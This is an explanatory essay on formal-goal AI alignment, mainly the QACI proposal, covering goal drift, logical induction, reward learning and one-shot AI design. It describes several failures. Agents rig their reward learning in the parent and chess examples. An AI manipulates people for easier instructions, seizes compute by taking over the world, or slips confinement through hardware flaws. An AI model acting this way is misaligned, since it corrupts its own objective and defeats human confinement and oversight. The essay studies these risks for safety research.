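# How an AI with a fixed formal goal would behave over time

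## What is fixed and what changes in an AI with a formal goal

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue ends that people would endorse. Most alignment research starts with existing systems and adjusts them, but a much smaller line of research, formal-goal alignment, starts with the goal. Its proponents want to specify, entirely in mathematics, a goal that would lead to good outcomes if pursued, and then build an AI that pursues it however capable the AI becomes. Such an AI would presumably run for a long time, during which it would learn, drop plans, and perhaps rewrite parts of itself or build a replacement. It is hard to discuss whether the goal would survive these changes without first distinguishing it from the rest of the AI.

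A formal goal is a complete mathematical expression that takes an action, or an outcome, and returns a score. "Complete" means that every symbol is defined, so a computer with unlimited time and memory could work out the score without asking anyone what a word means. For example, if an AI has to print a thousand bits, its score could be the number of ones. Its score could also be 1 if the first printed bit equals the binary digit of π at position 10^100, and 0 otherwise. Nobody knows that digit and no foreseeable computer could find it, but the definition of π determines it. Neither goal is worth giving to an AI, since being formal does not make a goal good.

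Unlike a formal goal, a goal in words, such as "keep the patients comfortable", has to be interpreted by whoever receives it. They have to decide what "patients" and "comfortable" mean. People mostly manage this with one another. An AI would interpret the words using its own concepts, and its interpretation might change after another year of learning. The constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its model Claude is guidance of this sort.

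A goal learned from feedback is different because it isn't written anywhere in the system, so researchers have to infer it from behaviour. People rate the system's outputs, the ratings are converted to numbers, and an algorithm adjusts the system's parameters until it produces more of what people rated highly. Although this training is mathematical, the finished system need not use those numbers when it chooses what to do.

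Models also need to learn less from feedback than researchers once expected. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* describes how language models absorb values from the human text they train on, and quotes the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso's view that the result "understands human values fairly innately now". If he is right, and if that understanding holds up in much more capable systems, there is much less reason to write a goal as a formula. The case for formal goals depends on doubting that the understanding will hold up in those systems.

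### Why mathematics

*Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change* (carado, 2023) divides the work into two jobs. The first is to find a formal goal that leads to good worlds when something pursues it, and the second is to design an AI that takes a formal goal as input and returns actions that pursue it. Neither job is useful alone, and doing only the second is worse than useless, because an AI that faithfully pursues any formal goal will also pursue a bad one. carado is the pen name of Tamsin Leake, who founded the European non-profit Orthogonal to pursue this programme.

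carado insisted on mathematics because an AI's ontology, the set of concepts it uses to describe the world, doesn't stay fixed. Ontologies, she wrote, "break and reshape as the AI learns and changes". A goal that depends on the AI's present concepts could therefore lose its meaning (an ontological crisis), just as a modern physician cannot act on an instruction to balance a patient's humours, which a medieval physician would have understood. The value of a fully defined mathematical expression does not change in this way. carado therefore looked for a goal that gives good results from some level of capability onward, and treated ensuring that the AI is past that level at launch as a separate problem.

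One of the readers who objected to the post pointed out that people still dispute the foundations of mathematics, so an AI's mathematics could drift along with the rest of its ideas. This objection seems weak for much of a formal goal. Philosophers can disagree about what numbers are and still agree on what a given program prints, and much of a formal goal is settled in the same way. The objection is stronger where the goal refers to the physical world, as any useful goal must at some point.

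Another reader doubted that morality fits in a formula, because he could not reduce his own moral judgement to one and would not trust himself to obey the result. The essay *The formal goal is a pointer* answers that the formula has to pick out human values, not state them, just as "the number written on the card in that envelope" picks out a number for somebody who has not opened the envelope. The AI would then have to work out what the formula picks out, and would be uncertain for a long time.

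That uncertainty is one reason why the two jobs do not cover the whole subject. Leake's 2023 list of the parts of the plan included "how a formally aligned AI would actually run over time". An expression assigns fixed scores, but it does not specify how a machine with limited computing power operates from day to day while it is still finding out what those scores are.

### QACI and two other candidates

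Leake's main candidate for the goal is the question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI (pronounced "quashy"). Before the AI starts, someone stores a long, unmistakable piece of data, called the question, on a computer. Some time later, a person's answer appears on a computer too. The formal goal describes how to find the question in the history of the universe, replace it with other data of the same length, and work out what the person would then have answered. The replacement question that matters is a request for a good way to score the AI's possible actions. The hypothetical answer is a piece of mathematics that gives each action a score, and the AI looks for the action it expects to score highest. Nobody ever actually asks the person that question, so the AI has to estimate the answer.

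Pointing at data is attractive because a string of bits is the same string under any physics. Researchers at Orthogonal have argued that a goal like "make as many diamonds as possible" is harder to formalise, because one would first have to define a diamond in terms that survive every revision of physics. QACI still involves physics, because its formula has to locate the bits in a world. Leake and Julia Persson, who were colleagues at Orthogonal and wrote the proposal out in full, do this with pairs of small programs. One program extracts the data from a complete state of the world, and the other puts altered data back. The formula gives more weight to pairs that are simple and quick to run, and to altered worlds that share most of their past with the real one. If this search picks out the wrong bits, the goal refers to the wrong answer, even if the rest of the mathematics is exact.

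Leake has also proposed insulated goal-programs, in which the AI's only goal is to run a particular program that its designers expect to contain desirable worlds eventually. PreDCA, by the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, would have the AI work out which agent preceded it and carry out that agent's values, though Kosoy does not seem to have meant it as a formal goal in Leake's sense. Both proposals need exact mathematical definitions of ordinary notions. For PreDCA these include causality and agency, which are hard to define exactly. Insulated goal-programs mainly need a definition of running a program, and the hard part is writing the program itself.

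### How far the programme has got

No AI with a goal of this kind exists. The first of the two jobs has a detailed draft. Leake and Persson believed that their version had "most critical details filled in", and it does run from basic set theory to a score for each action, but several pieces are placeholders. The model of physics is a sketch based on a quantum version of the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. When different hypotheses about the world lead to different scorings, the draft averages them. Leake and Persson were unsure about this and mention an alternative, a bargaining rule that might prevent threats between the scorings. The scheme also tags genuine answers with a signature that must be easy for people to compute but impossible for the AI to compute by any method. They suggest that this might require people to use a quantum computer and the AI to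 be confined to ordinary ones.

Work on the second job has barely begun. In the draft, the AI is just a symbol standing for a program that is assumed to be good at making "a high-expected-score guess", and nobody has shown how to build that program.

The effort was always small. A commenter on the launch announcement, *Orthogonal: a new agent foundations alignment organization*, already regretted how little discussion the agenda drew. An annual survey of the field, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), named Leake and Persson as the people working on QACI, estimated the staff at one to ten, and listed one output for the year and $55,000 in publicly announced funding. It found no published critiques, probably more because few people had read the work than because it had few problems.

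The following edition, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), does not mention QACI in its chapter on theory or in its lists of inactive groups and groups with no public output that year. Arb Research cautions that an omission is not strong evidence. In March 2026, Leake's donation page still had the text from the launch, with QACI as the foremost agenda and significant progress expected within "months to years". In April 2026, the first post listed under carado on the forum LessWrong was about the AI's starting assumptions, the same subject as the one output of 2024. Orthogonal does not appear to have announced a closure, but it does not appear to have published much either, so a reasonable guess is that the work is dormant or close to it.

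Researchers are still studying questions about an AI with a fixed goal, even if work on QACI has stopped, and most of these questions do not depend on QACI being the right formula. Arb Research counted three people working on Kosoy's wider theory of agents and up to ten on "tiling agents", the study of how a system could modify itself and keep its goals. It estimated that more than 500 worked on the mainstream approach of adjusting trained models based on their outputs.

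### Taking the agent apart

An AI with a formal goal has, at least on paper, five parts that one can consider separately.

- The goal expression is the formula that assigns scores.
- The world-model is what the AI believes about what exists and what its actions would cause. In QACI this includes beliefs about where in the universe the question data sits.
- The estimate is the AI's current best guess at what the expression evaluates to. With the π goal, it might be "one half either way" for as long as the AI runs.
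- The policy is the rule that says what the AI does in each situation it may meet.
- The code is the program that implements the other four.

The world-model, the estimate and the policy can all change completely while the goal stays the same. In a capable AI they should change, since an agent that never revised them would be bad at pursuing any goal. Some changes to the code, such as a faster search routine, also leave the goal the same, but others change what the AI pursues. For example, if an edit elsewhere in the program flips the sign of every score before the AI compares them, the AI will seek whatever the goal formula ranks lowest, even though the formula itself is unchanged. An intact formula in memory therefore doesn't prove that the AI pursues it.

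Even the expression can change, as long as the comparisons between actions come out the same. Replacing 2*x* with *x* + *x* changes only the text. Multiplying every score by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to every score, preserves the comparisons, so the AI makes the same choices.

An AI with a fixed goal can change its behavior when the goal refers to something in the world that changes. If the goal is "score actions by the rule in the latest letter from Anna", the AI will behave differently when Anna writes a new letter, but its goal will be the same because it always referred to whichever letter was latest. QACI avoids this source of change. Leake and Persson require the question to come earlier in history than a certain record made before the launch, so the hypothetical branches off from a past that the AI cannot later alter. The AI's knowledge of that past can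 still change a great deal.

A real AI may not fit the five-part picture. The essay *What I mean by "alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all"* argues that most of the difficulty of alignment lies in pointing a powerful system at any goal, and it explicitly does not assume that a practical AI will have a tidy "goal slot" where someone could put an objective. Today's language models have no such slot. The designers of a formal-goal AI would have to create one and make sure that the rest of the system pursues the objective in it.

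### The decision rule

With the parts separated, the rule for choosing an action is short. At time *t*, the AI picks the action with the highest expected score under the beliefs it holds at *t*:

a_t = argmax_a Σ_w P_t(w) · U(w, a)

Here U(w, a) is the score that the goal expression gives to action *a* if the world is *w*, and P_t(w) is the probability that the AI assigns to *w* at time *t*. The sum runs over all worlds the AI considers possible, and "argmax" means the action with the largest sum. An AI that cannot compute U exactly must also average over U's possible values, as with the digit of π.

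Only P has a *t* attached, so the AI's probabilities can change over time while U stays fixed. Suppose there are two possible worlds and two actions. Action A scores 10 in the first world and 0 in the second, while action B scores 4 in both. On Monday the AI gives the first world a probability of 0.7, so A has an expected score of 7 and the AI picks it over B. By Friday new evidence has lowered that probability to 0.3, so A's expected score is 3 and the AI picks B. The score of each action in each world has stayed the same, though someone who watched only the actions might conclude that the AI had changed its goal.

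If U were indexed by time *t*, the formula would describe an agent whose standards could change from Monday to Friday. Such an agent is mathematically possible, but the proposal is to keep U fixed. It is unclear whether a machine that learns and rewrites itself can keep it fixed.

In Leake and Persson's draft, the rule runs only once. Their AI receives a fixed body of observations and outputs a single action, so there is hardly a sequence of times. The subscript starts to matter when an AI acts repeatedly.

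### Goal drift

Goal drift is a change over time in what a system actually pursues. This definition doesn't depend on the stated goal, so it covers the case of the flipped sign, where the stated goal is intact but the behaviour serves a different one. It also applies to systems that have no stated goal inside them.

Changes in a person's beliefs or plans can look like goal drift. A father who has been giving his daughter leftover antibiotics for a cold stops when he reads that they do nothing against viruses. His belief has changed, but he wants her well as much as before. A woman on her way to the airport finds the motorway closed and takes the train to catch the same flight, so only her plan has changed. In drift, the goal itself changes. A man takes up running for his health, and three years later he is training on an injured knee to take a minute off his best time, though he may still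 say that he runs for his health.

In principle, one can test whether a change in behaviour came from new beliefs or a new goal by restoring the system's old beliefs in the same situation and seeing whether it makes its old choice. The AI in the example above would go back to action A if its probability were restored to 0.7, so only its beliefs had changed. If it still chose B, its goal might have changed, although a poorer search or a plain error could produce the same result. In practice, one can rarely restore a system's beliefs this precisely, so an outside observer usually has to infer from its behaviour what changed.

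## Learning what a fixed goal requires

An AI with a formal goal can reverse its behaviour without goal drift, because it may be unsure what its goal expression evaluates to. In the earlier example, the goal is to print the binary digit of π at position 10^100. An AI that has to print a bit today can only guess, and it might print 1. If it later discovers a fast way to compute distant digits and finds that this one is 0, it will print 0 from then on.

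The reversals could be much bigger with QACI, because the AI has to estimate what scoring rule a person would have written down, and a revised estimate could change everything it does at once. The AI's behavior therefore depends heavily on how it forms its estimates and on whether it can influence what it is estimating.

### Not knowing the world and not knowing the mathematics

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) describes a computer with an input wire and an output wire, running a known algorithm. Someone might be unable to predict the output because the input came from a coin toss they didn't see. This is empirical uncertainty, and they have to look at the coin to remove it. They might also be unable to predict the output because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, and they haven't worked that out. This is logical uncertainty, which they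 can remove by thinking alone.

Standard probability theory handles uncertainty about a coin toss well but cannot represent uncertainty about a digit of π. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of π is in fact a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, because any statement implies a truth of arithmetic. A reasoner who obeys the theory must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Any real machine has to be uncertain about some mathematics, so it cannot be an ideal Bayesian reasoner.

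Most agents would have a mixture of empirical and logical uncertainty. QACI is unusual because most of the empirical uncertainty is built into the goal. In the dialogue Leake wrote to explain the proposal, the goal expression already contains a weighted sum over hypotheses about what exists and where in it the AI is. She left logical facts out of the expression for the AI to work out. The designers fix the weights and the observations beforehand, so each action has one settled score, and an AI that doesn't know this score is, strictly speaking, uncertain only about mathematics. Evidence from the world still helps, as a calculator's display helps someone who wants to know a product. A library of human writing gives the AI a good deal of evidence about what a person would answer to a question, and so about the value of an expression that contains the answer.

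### The pointer argument

People often object that nobody could compute QACI, and they are right. The expression refers to universes that run forward from their first moment. As Leake and Persson write it, it also sums over programs that always halt, and no general method can decide which programs those are. So no computation that has to finish could reliably give the exact value.

*The formal goal is a pointer* accepts this and argues that it does no harm. The argument has four premises:

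- Designers do not need to know human values to give an AI a goal that refers to them. They only need an expression that picks them out.
- A sufficiently capable AI will form an accurate picture of human values whatever its own goal is, because people are part of the world it is modelling.
- If the process that the expression describes would in fact end in those values, a capable AI can work that out without running the process.
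- An AI that pursues the expression will act on its best estimate of the value.

If all four hold, the AI ends up pursuing human values even though nobody, including the AI, ever evaluates the formula. The essay's target is "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.

The safest of the four claims is that one can refer to something without knowing what it is, as the example of the card in the unopened envelope showed. It is also fairly easy to accept that an AI much more capable than people would understand what people value.

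The argument depends mostly on the claim that an AI can tell where the process ends without running it. To defend this claim, Leake considers all the worlds that start in some simple state and lead to a particular room with three people in it, and asks whether one of the three is more likely to be thinking about his father or about the pope's uncle. An exact answer would require the history of the universe, but anyone who knows him can answer with some confidence.

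One speaker in the dialogue objects that people guess well about other people because they are people themselves, and an AI isn't. The reply is that the AI could ask people. This reply seems weak for the first AI in Leake's plan, since she wants to seal it off from the world except for its output. But Leake and Persson intend to give it a copy of Wikipedia, other large parts of the internet and a language model, which would probably help more.

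The example is also simpler than the task. It offers only two options, the father and the pope's uncle, and one of them is implausible. A QACI AI has to rank a huge number of possible actions by a scoring rule that nobody has written, and a reasoner could be good at guessing a man's thoughts but poor at this ranking. It might also do harm while its estimates are still poor. A commenter noted that an AI capable of such guesses could also design advanced nanotechnology, so the argument assumes a very powerful machine from the start.

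Even if the AI can estimate the formula's value, the essay concedes that the argument only works if the formula picks out the right thing. If it doesn't, a capable AI will realise that its makers tried to specify their values and failed, and will maximise whatever the formula does pick out. Leake works on each of her two jobs as if the other were done. That is reasonable, but the jobs may not be independent. The argument that the AI can guess well assumes that it knows the world it is guessing about. If the formula gave most of its weight to worlds very unlike ours, it would pick out the wrong thing and also be harder to estimate.

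### Whose values, and on what scale

QACI refers to a particular person's answers, and a commenter on the essay asked what would happen if that person were the wrong one. The commenter gave the examples of Mao Zedong and Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed amid fraud. Perhaps their underlying values were good and they miscalculated. Or perhaps no amount of further thought would have led them to good conclusions, in which case the designers need a way to choose a better person.

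A defender of the essay was 60% confident that both men, and nearly everyone else, would converge on almost the same values if they were rational enough. The defender agreed that the problem was huge if that was wrong, but took some comfort in the likely candidates being alignment researchers, who tend to be altruistic. The commenter answered that people could have said the same of Bankman-Fried before the disaster, which seems right.

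The defender was willing to accept even Bankman-Fried's extrapolated values, but the commenter would not trust their own, because a person's values may change if they go from living in an ordinary society to controlling the universe. The young, idealistic Mao, for example, should not have trusted his later self. The commenter preferred to design a social process that most people could justifiably trust, and to aim the AI at that process.

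Leake's design partly allows for this. The hypothetical person can think for a while and write something that becomes the question in another hypothetical interval, and this repeats until an answer begins with an agreed phrase that marks it as final. Leake expects that a reasonable person would use this process to ask for everyone to be able to reflect and choose their own values, rather than fix their own present tastes forever. But the outcome still depends on the judgement of whoever is in that room with an extraordinary amount of power. That is the situation the commenter worried about, and the defender's 60% is only a guess.

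The commenter also raised moral uncertainty, or uncertainty about which moral theory is right. Philosophers are still working on how to act under it, and the commenter thought it unsafe to assume that an AI would get this right by default. The defender replied that an AI with the right pointer would do better than any human, and that moral uncertainty is just part of maximising expected utility. The commenter answered that some moral theories are incompatible with expected utility, and that it is unclear how to weigh the compatible ones against each other.

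The weighing is hard because the result can depend on the scale of each theory's scores. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.6 to a theory on which action A scores 10 and B scores 0, and 0.4 to a theory on which A scores 0 and B scores 100. The average scores are 6 for A and 40 for B, so B wins. Dividing the second theory's scores by 100 doesn't change how it ranks the actions, but the averages become 6 and 0.4, so A wins. The defender wanted to solve this problem by bounding utilities. Bounds produce an answer, but someone has to choose them, and in a case like this that choice determines which action wins.

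I think the commenter and the defender were partly talking about different reasoners.

Once the goal expression is complete, the AI has no moral uncertainty of this sort. Each action has one score, and when the AI is unsure what that score is, its decision rule is to average over the possibilities. The hypothetical person who has to write down a scoring rule does face moral uncertainty. So do Leake and Persson, because averaging scoring rules requires putting them on a common scale.

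They also disagreed about whether an AI would reason honestly about its goal. The defender blamed most human evil on overconfidence, which they said evolved because liars could mostly escape detection by believing their own lies. They argued that an AI with no reason to deceive itself would not do so. The commenter replied that an AI has to learn its social skills somewhere, and that developers already penalise models for saying things the developers dislike and will probably penalise thoughts as well. If the commenter is right, training could distort an AI's beliefs about its goal before it had done any of the mathematics.

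### When thinking is worth its cost

An AI that is unsure about its goal can often think for longer before it acts. Suppose the goal expression gives a score of 1 to one of two actions, A and B, and 0 to the other. The AI has a credence of 0.6 that A scores 1. Thinking for longer lowers its score by 0.05, and the AI expects its credence in A to end up at either 0.9 (with probability 0.625) or 0.1 (with probability 0.375).

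If the AI acts now, it picks A and expects a score of 0.6. If it thinks first, it will pick A when its credence ends up at 0.9 and B when it ends up at 0.1. In both cases it will have a 0.9 chance of being right, so thinking first is worth

0.625 × 0.9 + 0.375 × 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85

The AI should think first as long as it loses less than 0.3 by doing so. Thinking helps only because it might lead the AI to switch to B. If thinking could only move its credence to 0.7 or 0.55, the AI would pick A either way and get nothing in return for the loss.

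The average of the AI's possible later credences is

0.625 × 0.9 + 0.375 × 0.1 = 0.5625 + 0.0375 = 0.6

which is its credence now. This has to be so if the AI's beliefs are in order. If it expected its credence to average 0.7 after thinking, it would already have grounds for 0.7 and should move there at once. The AI does know that a rise is more likely than a fall. But the rise would be 0.3 and the fall 0.5, and weighted by their probabilities these cancel exactly. It therefore cannot foresee a net change of mind in either direction, even though it can foresee a 37.5% chance of ending up doing B.

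By the same arithmetic, the AI has a reason to want more computing power, which would let it do more thinking. Leake says that an AI that cared only about its mathematical problem would, if it could, take over the world and kill everyone to get more computing power. She proposes confining the AI so tightly that it can usefully affect things only through the action it outputs.

### What logical induction guarantees

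The two-action example assumed that the AI's credences were sensible and that its later credences would, on average, equal its present ones. Bayesian probability theory ensures the second condition for empirical beliefs but cannot do so for beliefs about mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues set out to address this problem.

The reasoner's credences work like prices on a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents is a credence of one half. Every day a slow theorem prover announces more results, and traders buy and sell at the posted prices. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within some limit while its possible gains grow without limit. For example, if the market priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day. After the prover announced the theorem,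 the trader would gain 50 cents every day, and its possible losses would never have exceeded what it spent before the announcement.

A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can meet this criterion by simulating a growing mixture of such traders, each on a budget, and finding prices each day at which the mixture can earn almost nothing. Many good properties of the prices follow, because a trader could make money from prices that lacked them.

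- The price of each statement eventually settles. If it kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever.
- The settled prices are consistent with one another. Theorems end up at $1 and statements that the axioms refute end up at 0.
- The reasoner learns patterns before it can check them. Given an easily generated series of theorems, it comes to believe the *n*th by day *n*, even if the proof only arrives much later.
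- Where a series looks random to every efficient method, the reasoner learns the right frequency. If distant digits of π are hard to predict, it comes to give about 10% to each claim that such a digit is a 7.

The averaging property from the two-action example also holds, approximately. Write P_n for the reasoner's credence on day *n*, E_n for its expectation on that day, and *f*(*n*) for some later day. Then for an easily generated series of statements φ_n,

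P_n(φ_n) ≈ E_n[P_f(n)(φ_n)]

and the gap between the two sides shrinks to zero as *n* grows. A related theorem about trust in one's later beliefs bears on whether an AI could rely on a successor.

All of this holds only in the long run, and no program can compute how long that is. Suppose a program could take any statement and any margin and name a day after which, if the statement is provable, its price stays within that margin of $1. One could then test whether a statement is provable by searching both for a proof and for a price that falls outside a margin after the named day. The price of an unprovable statement never settles at $1, so one of the searches would always succeed. But no program can decide provability in a theory strong enough to describe computations, so no program can name these days.

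The criterion doesn't constrain prices on any particular day. The market would still satisfy it if its first million days of prices were replaced with random numbers. Calibration has a similar weakness. About 80% of the statements that the reasoner prices near 80% turn out true, provided that this frequency converges. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a series of statements divided into blocks, each ten times longer than the last, in which a single unpredictable digit of π decides every statement in a block. A good reasoner should price each statement at 50%, yet after a billion days the large majority of the statements it priced this way may have been true.

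This is a problem for a formal-goal AI, because it needs an estimate of one particular expression when it has to act. One of the stronger results on bias assumes that the reasoner learns whether earlier statements are true before it has to assign a probability to the next. But nobody tells the AI the true QACI score of an action. And if the value depended on a statement that the axioms neither prove nor refute, the AI's probability for that statement would settle strictly between 0 and 1, and the AI would stay unsure forever.

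The reasoner also cannot concentrate on the question that matters, because the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues has no mechanism for deciding what to think about. The AI in the two-action example, by contrast, chose to think about A and B and knew what resources that would take. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm's running time as "abysmal". Logical induction therefore partly supports the pointer argument. A reasoner can have orderly beliefs about computations it will never run, but no theorem guarantees that the reasoner's estimate of QACI would be any good by the time it acted.

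### Goals that the learner can steer

So far the AI has been learning about a value that was already settled. A goal can also refer to something that hasn't happened yet, and then the AI may be able to control what it learns. For instance, the AI that follows the latest letter from Anna might serve its goal better by dictating her next one.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward function, the rule that scores outcomes, while they are already acting on it. Its main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and takes the answer as final. Banking is easier to do well at, so the banker's reward function gives 10 and the doctor's gives 1. A child who knows that its mother would say "banker" and its father "doctor" will ask its mother. It will do so even if asking her carries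 a penalty of 1, because it still gets 9, compared with 1 from asking its father. Yet the penalty makes asking her the worse choice under both reward functions.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *unriggable* if the reward function that the agent should expect to end up with is the same whatever it does. In symbols, the sum

Σ_h P(h | π) · e(h)

has to be the same for every policy π, from any point in the agent's life. Here *h* is a complete history of actions and observations, and *e*(*h*) is the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after that history. The child who knows that its parents disagree fails the test, since the sum is the banker's function if it asks its mother and the doctor's if it asks its father. This is the averaging property again, with the extra demand that no course of action can shift the average.

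Now suppose that the child thinks each parent equally likely to say either thing, independently of the other. Whomever it asks, the chance of "banker" is one half, so the process is unriggable. But if the parents would in fact disagree, the child's choice of parent still settles its career. The stricter condition, *uninfluenceable*, excludes this:

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

The sum runs over possible environments μ. The environment alone fixes how probable each reward function R is, and the history matters only as evidence about which environment the agent is in. The child meets this condition if it knows its parents agree but doesn't know on what. It can't meet the condition if the parents' answers are independent, because an environment where they disagree would have to make "banker" certain, to match the mother's answer, and also make "doctor" certain, to match the father's.

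A chess example shows why being unriggable is not enough. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it may swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Whether or not it swaps, there is a one-half chance that its reward will be for a white victory. It will swap anyway, since losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

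Armstrong and colleagues also simulated the career example on a small grid, with money and a stethoscope each one step away in different directions and a penalty of 0.1 per step. They treated the mother's answer as correct. One agent learned from whichever parent it asked first, and the other had the goal of doing what the mother would say if it asked her. When both parents would say "doctor", the first agent avoided asking. Its reward therefore stayed half banker and half doctor, and it took the money, which scored 4.9 by its own reward but −0.1 by the correct standard. The other agent went straight to the stethoscope and scored 0.9. When the parents' answers were independent, the first agent asked the father because he was closer, and scored 2.45 by the correct standard, compared with 5.0 for the other agent. The grid is tiny and was built to produce these failures, so the results illustrate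 the definitions but don't show how common the failures would be elsewhere.

### How QACI tries to prevent steering

The agent that did well on the grid had a hypothetical goal, which Armstrong and colleagues explain using the example of an agent that must maximise a reward written in an envelope. If somebody wrote the reward an hour ago, the agent cannot change it. If the reward is whatever the envelope contains an hour from now, the agent can write its own. If the goal is hypothetical, the reward is whatever the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on. The agent can still write a message and put it in the envelope, but it can't learn from that message what would otherwise have been there.

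QACI relies on both a past date and a hypothetical. In Leake's dialogue, one speaker points out that an AI could ask a person for instructions and wait, but that it would then manipulate the person into giving whatever answer made its job easiest. To prevent this, the question and the answer both date from before the launch. Leake also doesn't let the AI choose the hypothetical question, because it could choose one that manipulates the hypothetical person. The opening question is a fixed text, and any later ones come from the person's own answers.

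She then wants the whole goal to be a deterministic program that takes no input from sensors, users or the network while the AI runs, so its result would be as fixed as a digit of π. The AI's actions and observations could provide evidence about the result but not change it, which is what Armstrong and colleagues require of an uninfluenceable process. The AI would also have no motive to stay ignorant of its goal. The agent on the grid avoided its parents because its reward depended on what it had heard. If a QACI AI declined to think about its goal, its actions would be scored the same way, and it would choose worse ones.

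This protection depends on the definitions being right. As Armstrong and colleagues observe, a goal about asking a parent needs definitions of "asking" and "parent". QACI needs a formula that finds the right question and answer in a universe that might contain copies of both. Leake and Persson worried that attackers could produce their own copies of the question and make the formula select them, so they gave preference to the candidates closest in time. They also mention that the AI might be inside a hijacked simulation. The expression describes universes that include the AI and everything after it, so a forged question and answer in some later simulation could perhaps carry weight in the sum. In that case, the value would still be a single fixed number, but it would depend partly on what powerful agents do after the launch.

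One option in the draft also fits badly with the rule about input. Leake and Persson suggest that the AI's observations need not be a finished file. Code could fetch an entry's contents from the internet when the AI looked it up, and the AI would treat the whole as a static object. But the goal expression uses those observations to locate the AI in the world. If their contents depended on events during the run, the expression would too, and an AI that could affect what the code fetched might be able to influence its goal. A file completed before the launch would avoid this but would tell the AI less.

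Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify at run time will almost certainly be riggable. QACI avoids this by not letting people change the goal after launch, but that also means they could not fix the formula if it turned out to be wrong.

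## Acting once or acting repeatedly, and keeping to a plan

Leake wants people to launch what she calls a one-shot AI, a program that runs once, outputs one action and halts. Most theories of rational choice describe a sequential agent (Leake says "continuous AI"), which acts, observes what happened, updates its beliefs and acts again. The difference matters for an AI with a fixed goal, because a sequential agent makes a plan and has to carry it out later, when it may no longer prefer it.

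### One action, then a halt

Leake arrives at the one-shot design through a goal that fails. One speaker in her dialogue suggests asking the AI for an output that would make its predicted stimuli look like a nice world. An AI could achieve this by tampering with its own inputs, so Leake wants the mathematics to describe the whole universe from outside, with the AI somewhere in it, and to ask which action that AI should take. The same speaker later asks how the AI gets its next observation and chooses its next action. Leake's answer is that it doesn't. The design has five steps:

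1. People write a goal expression that gives every possible action a score between 0 and 1, and they confine the AI, which Leake calls AI₀.
2. AI₀ looks for the action with the highest expected score.
3. It outputs that action as a string of bits and halts.
4. People execute the string in a way they agreed on beforehand, for example as a Linux command.
5. The command, Leake expects, builds and launches a better AI, AI₁, which keeps running.

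Her post *one shot ai delegating embedded agency and decision theory* argues that this loses nothing, because a one-shot AI can produce any behaviour a sequential one can by outputting the code of a sequential AI. She admits that an AI might need to be cleverer to think of this than to update its beliefs as it goes along, but she expects designers could give it starting assumptions that point towards designing an AI.

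Step 1 assigns scores to actions, whereas textbook decision theory assigns them to worlds and has the agent work out which action leads to a good one. Leake's formula uses the world only to locate the person whose hypothetical answer determines the scores. AI₀ doesn't need to know that the formula describes the world it is running in, and it has no preferences about that world.

Scoring actions, though, changes AI₀'s goal more than it changes what AI₀ has to know about the world. Nobody could write out a score for every possible Linux command, so the hypothetical person would presumably write a rule that scores commands by their consequences. To apply that rule, AI₀ would have to predict what AI₁ would do once launched. Leake herself relies on such predictions when she says AI₀ will understand that AI₁ has to survive in a physical world.

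The design also assumes that the output is AI₀'s only channel to the world. But a computer that runs for a month before it outputs anything draws power the whole time, and it may have hardware flaws that a clever program could exploit to get more computing power. AI₀ is therefore limited to one action only if the confinement works. The open problems listed at the end of the dialogue include how to confine AI₀ this well or, alternatively, how to make its side effects safe. Another is how to turn the scheme into a continuous AI, which Leake marks as possibly too dangerous to publish.

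### What the second AI has to handle

*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls agents "dualistic" if they exist outside their environment and interact with it only in set ways. Most theories of rational agency assume agents like this, although no real machine is one. Leake's AI₀ is an attempt to build something close enough, using confinement to limit it to set interactions. AI₀ never has to interpret the effects of its own actions or recognise itself in what it observes. It also has no past, so it has no earlier plan to keep to.

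AI₁ has to do all of this while being smaller than the world it models, made of the same kind of parts, and without a clean boundary where inputs arrive and outputs leave. The full-text version of *Embedded Agency* divides the resulting difficulties into four problems. Decision theory concerns how an agent should choose when it is part of the world it is choosing about. Embedded world-models concerns how an agent can model a world too big to fit inside it. Robust delegation is building a successor that serves the original goal, and subsystem alignment is keeping an agent's own parts from working against it. AI₀ has to solve these four problems on paper, as an engineer would, and halt before it can see whether the solution works.

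Leake thinks this is still easier than having people solve them. An AI that knows its output is a program that will run in a world will notice that the program must cope with that world. She is less sure that decision theory can be handed over in the same way. She suggests that with QACI, the hypothetical person could insist that AI₁ use whichever decision theory the person prefers. Part of the problem would then go back to a human, who in the dialogue has about a week per question but can pass notes on to further hypothetical weeks.

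A critic of alignment plans in general had argued that controlling an AI always requires a feedback loop that detects and corrects errors. Leake replied that AI₀ has no such loop and doesn't need one, since it could design AI₁ with so much error correction that AI₁'s copies would get corrupted "approximately 0 times until heat death". She assumes that before AI₀ does any irreversible damage, it will be aligned enough to recognise a bad outcome and capable enough to prevent it. That is a very high standard for an untested machine, and the only argument that AI₀ would meet it is how capable it would be.

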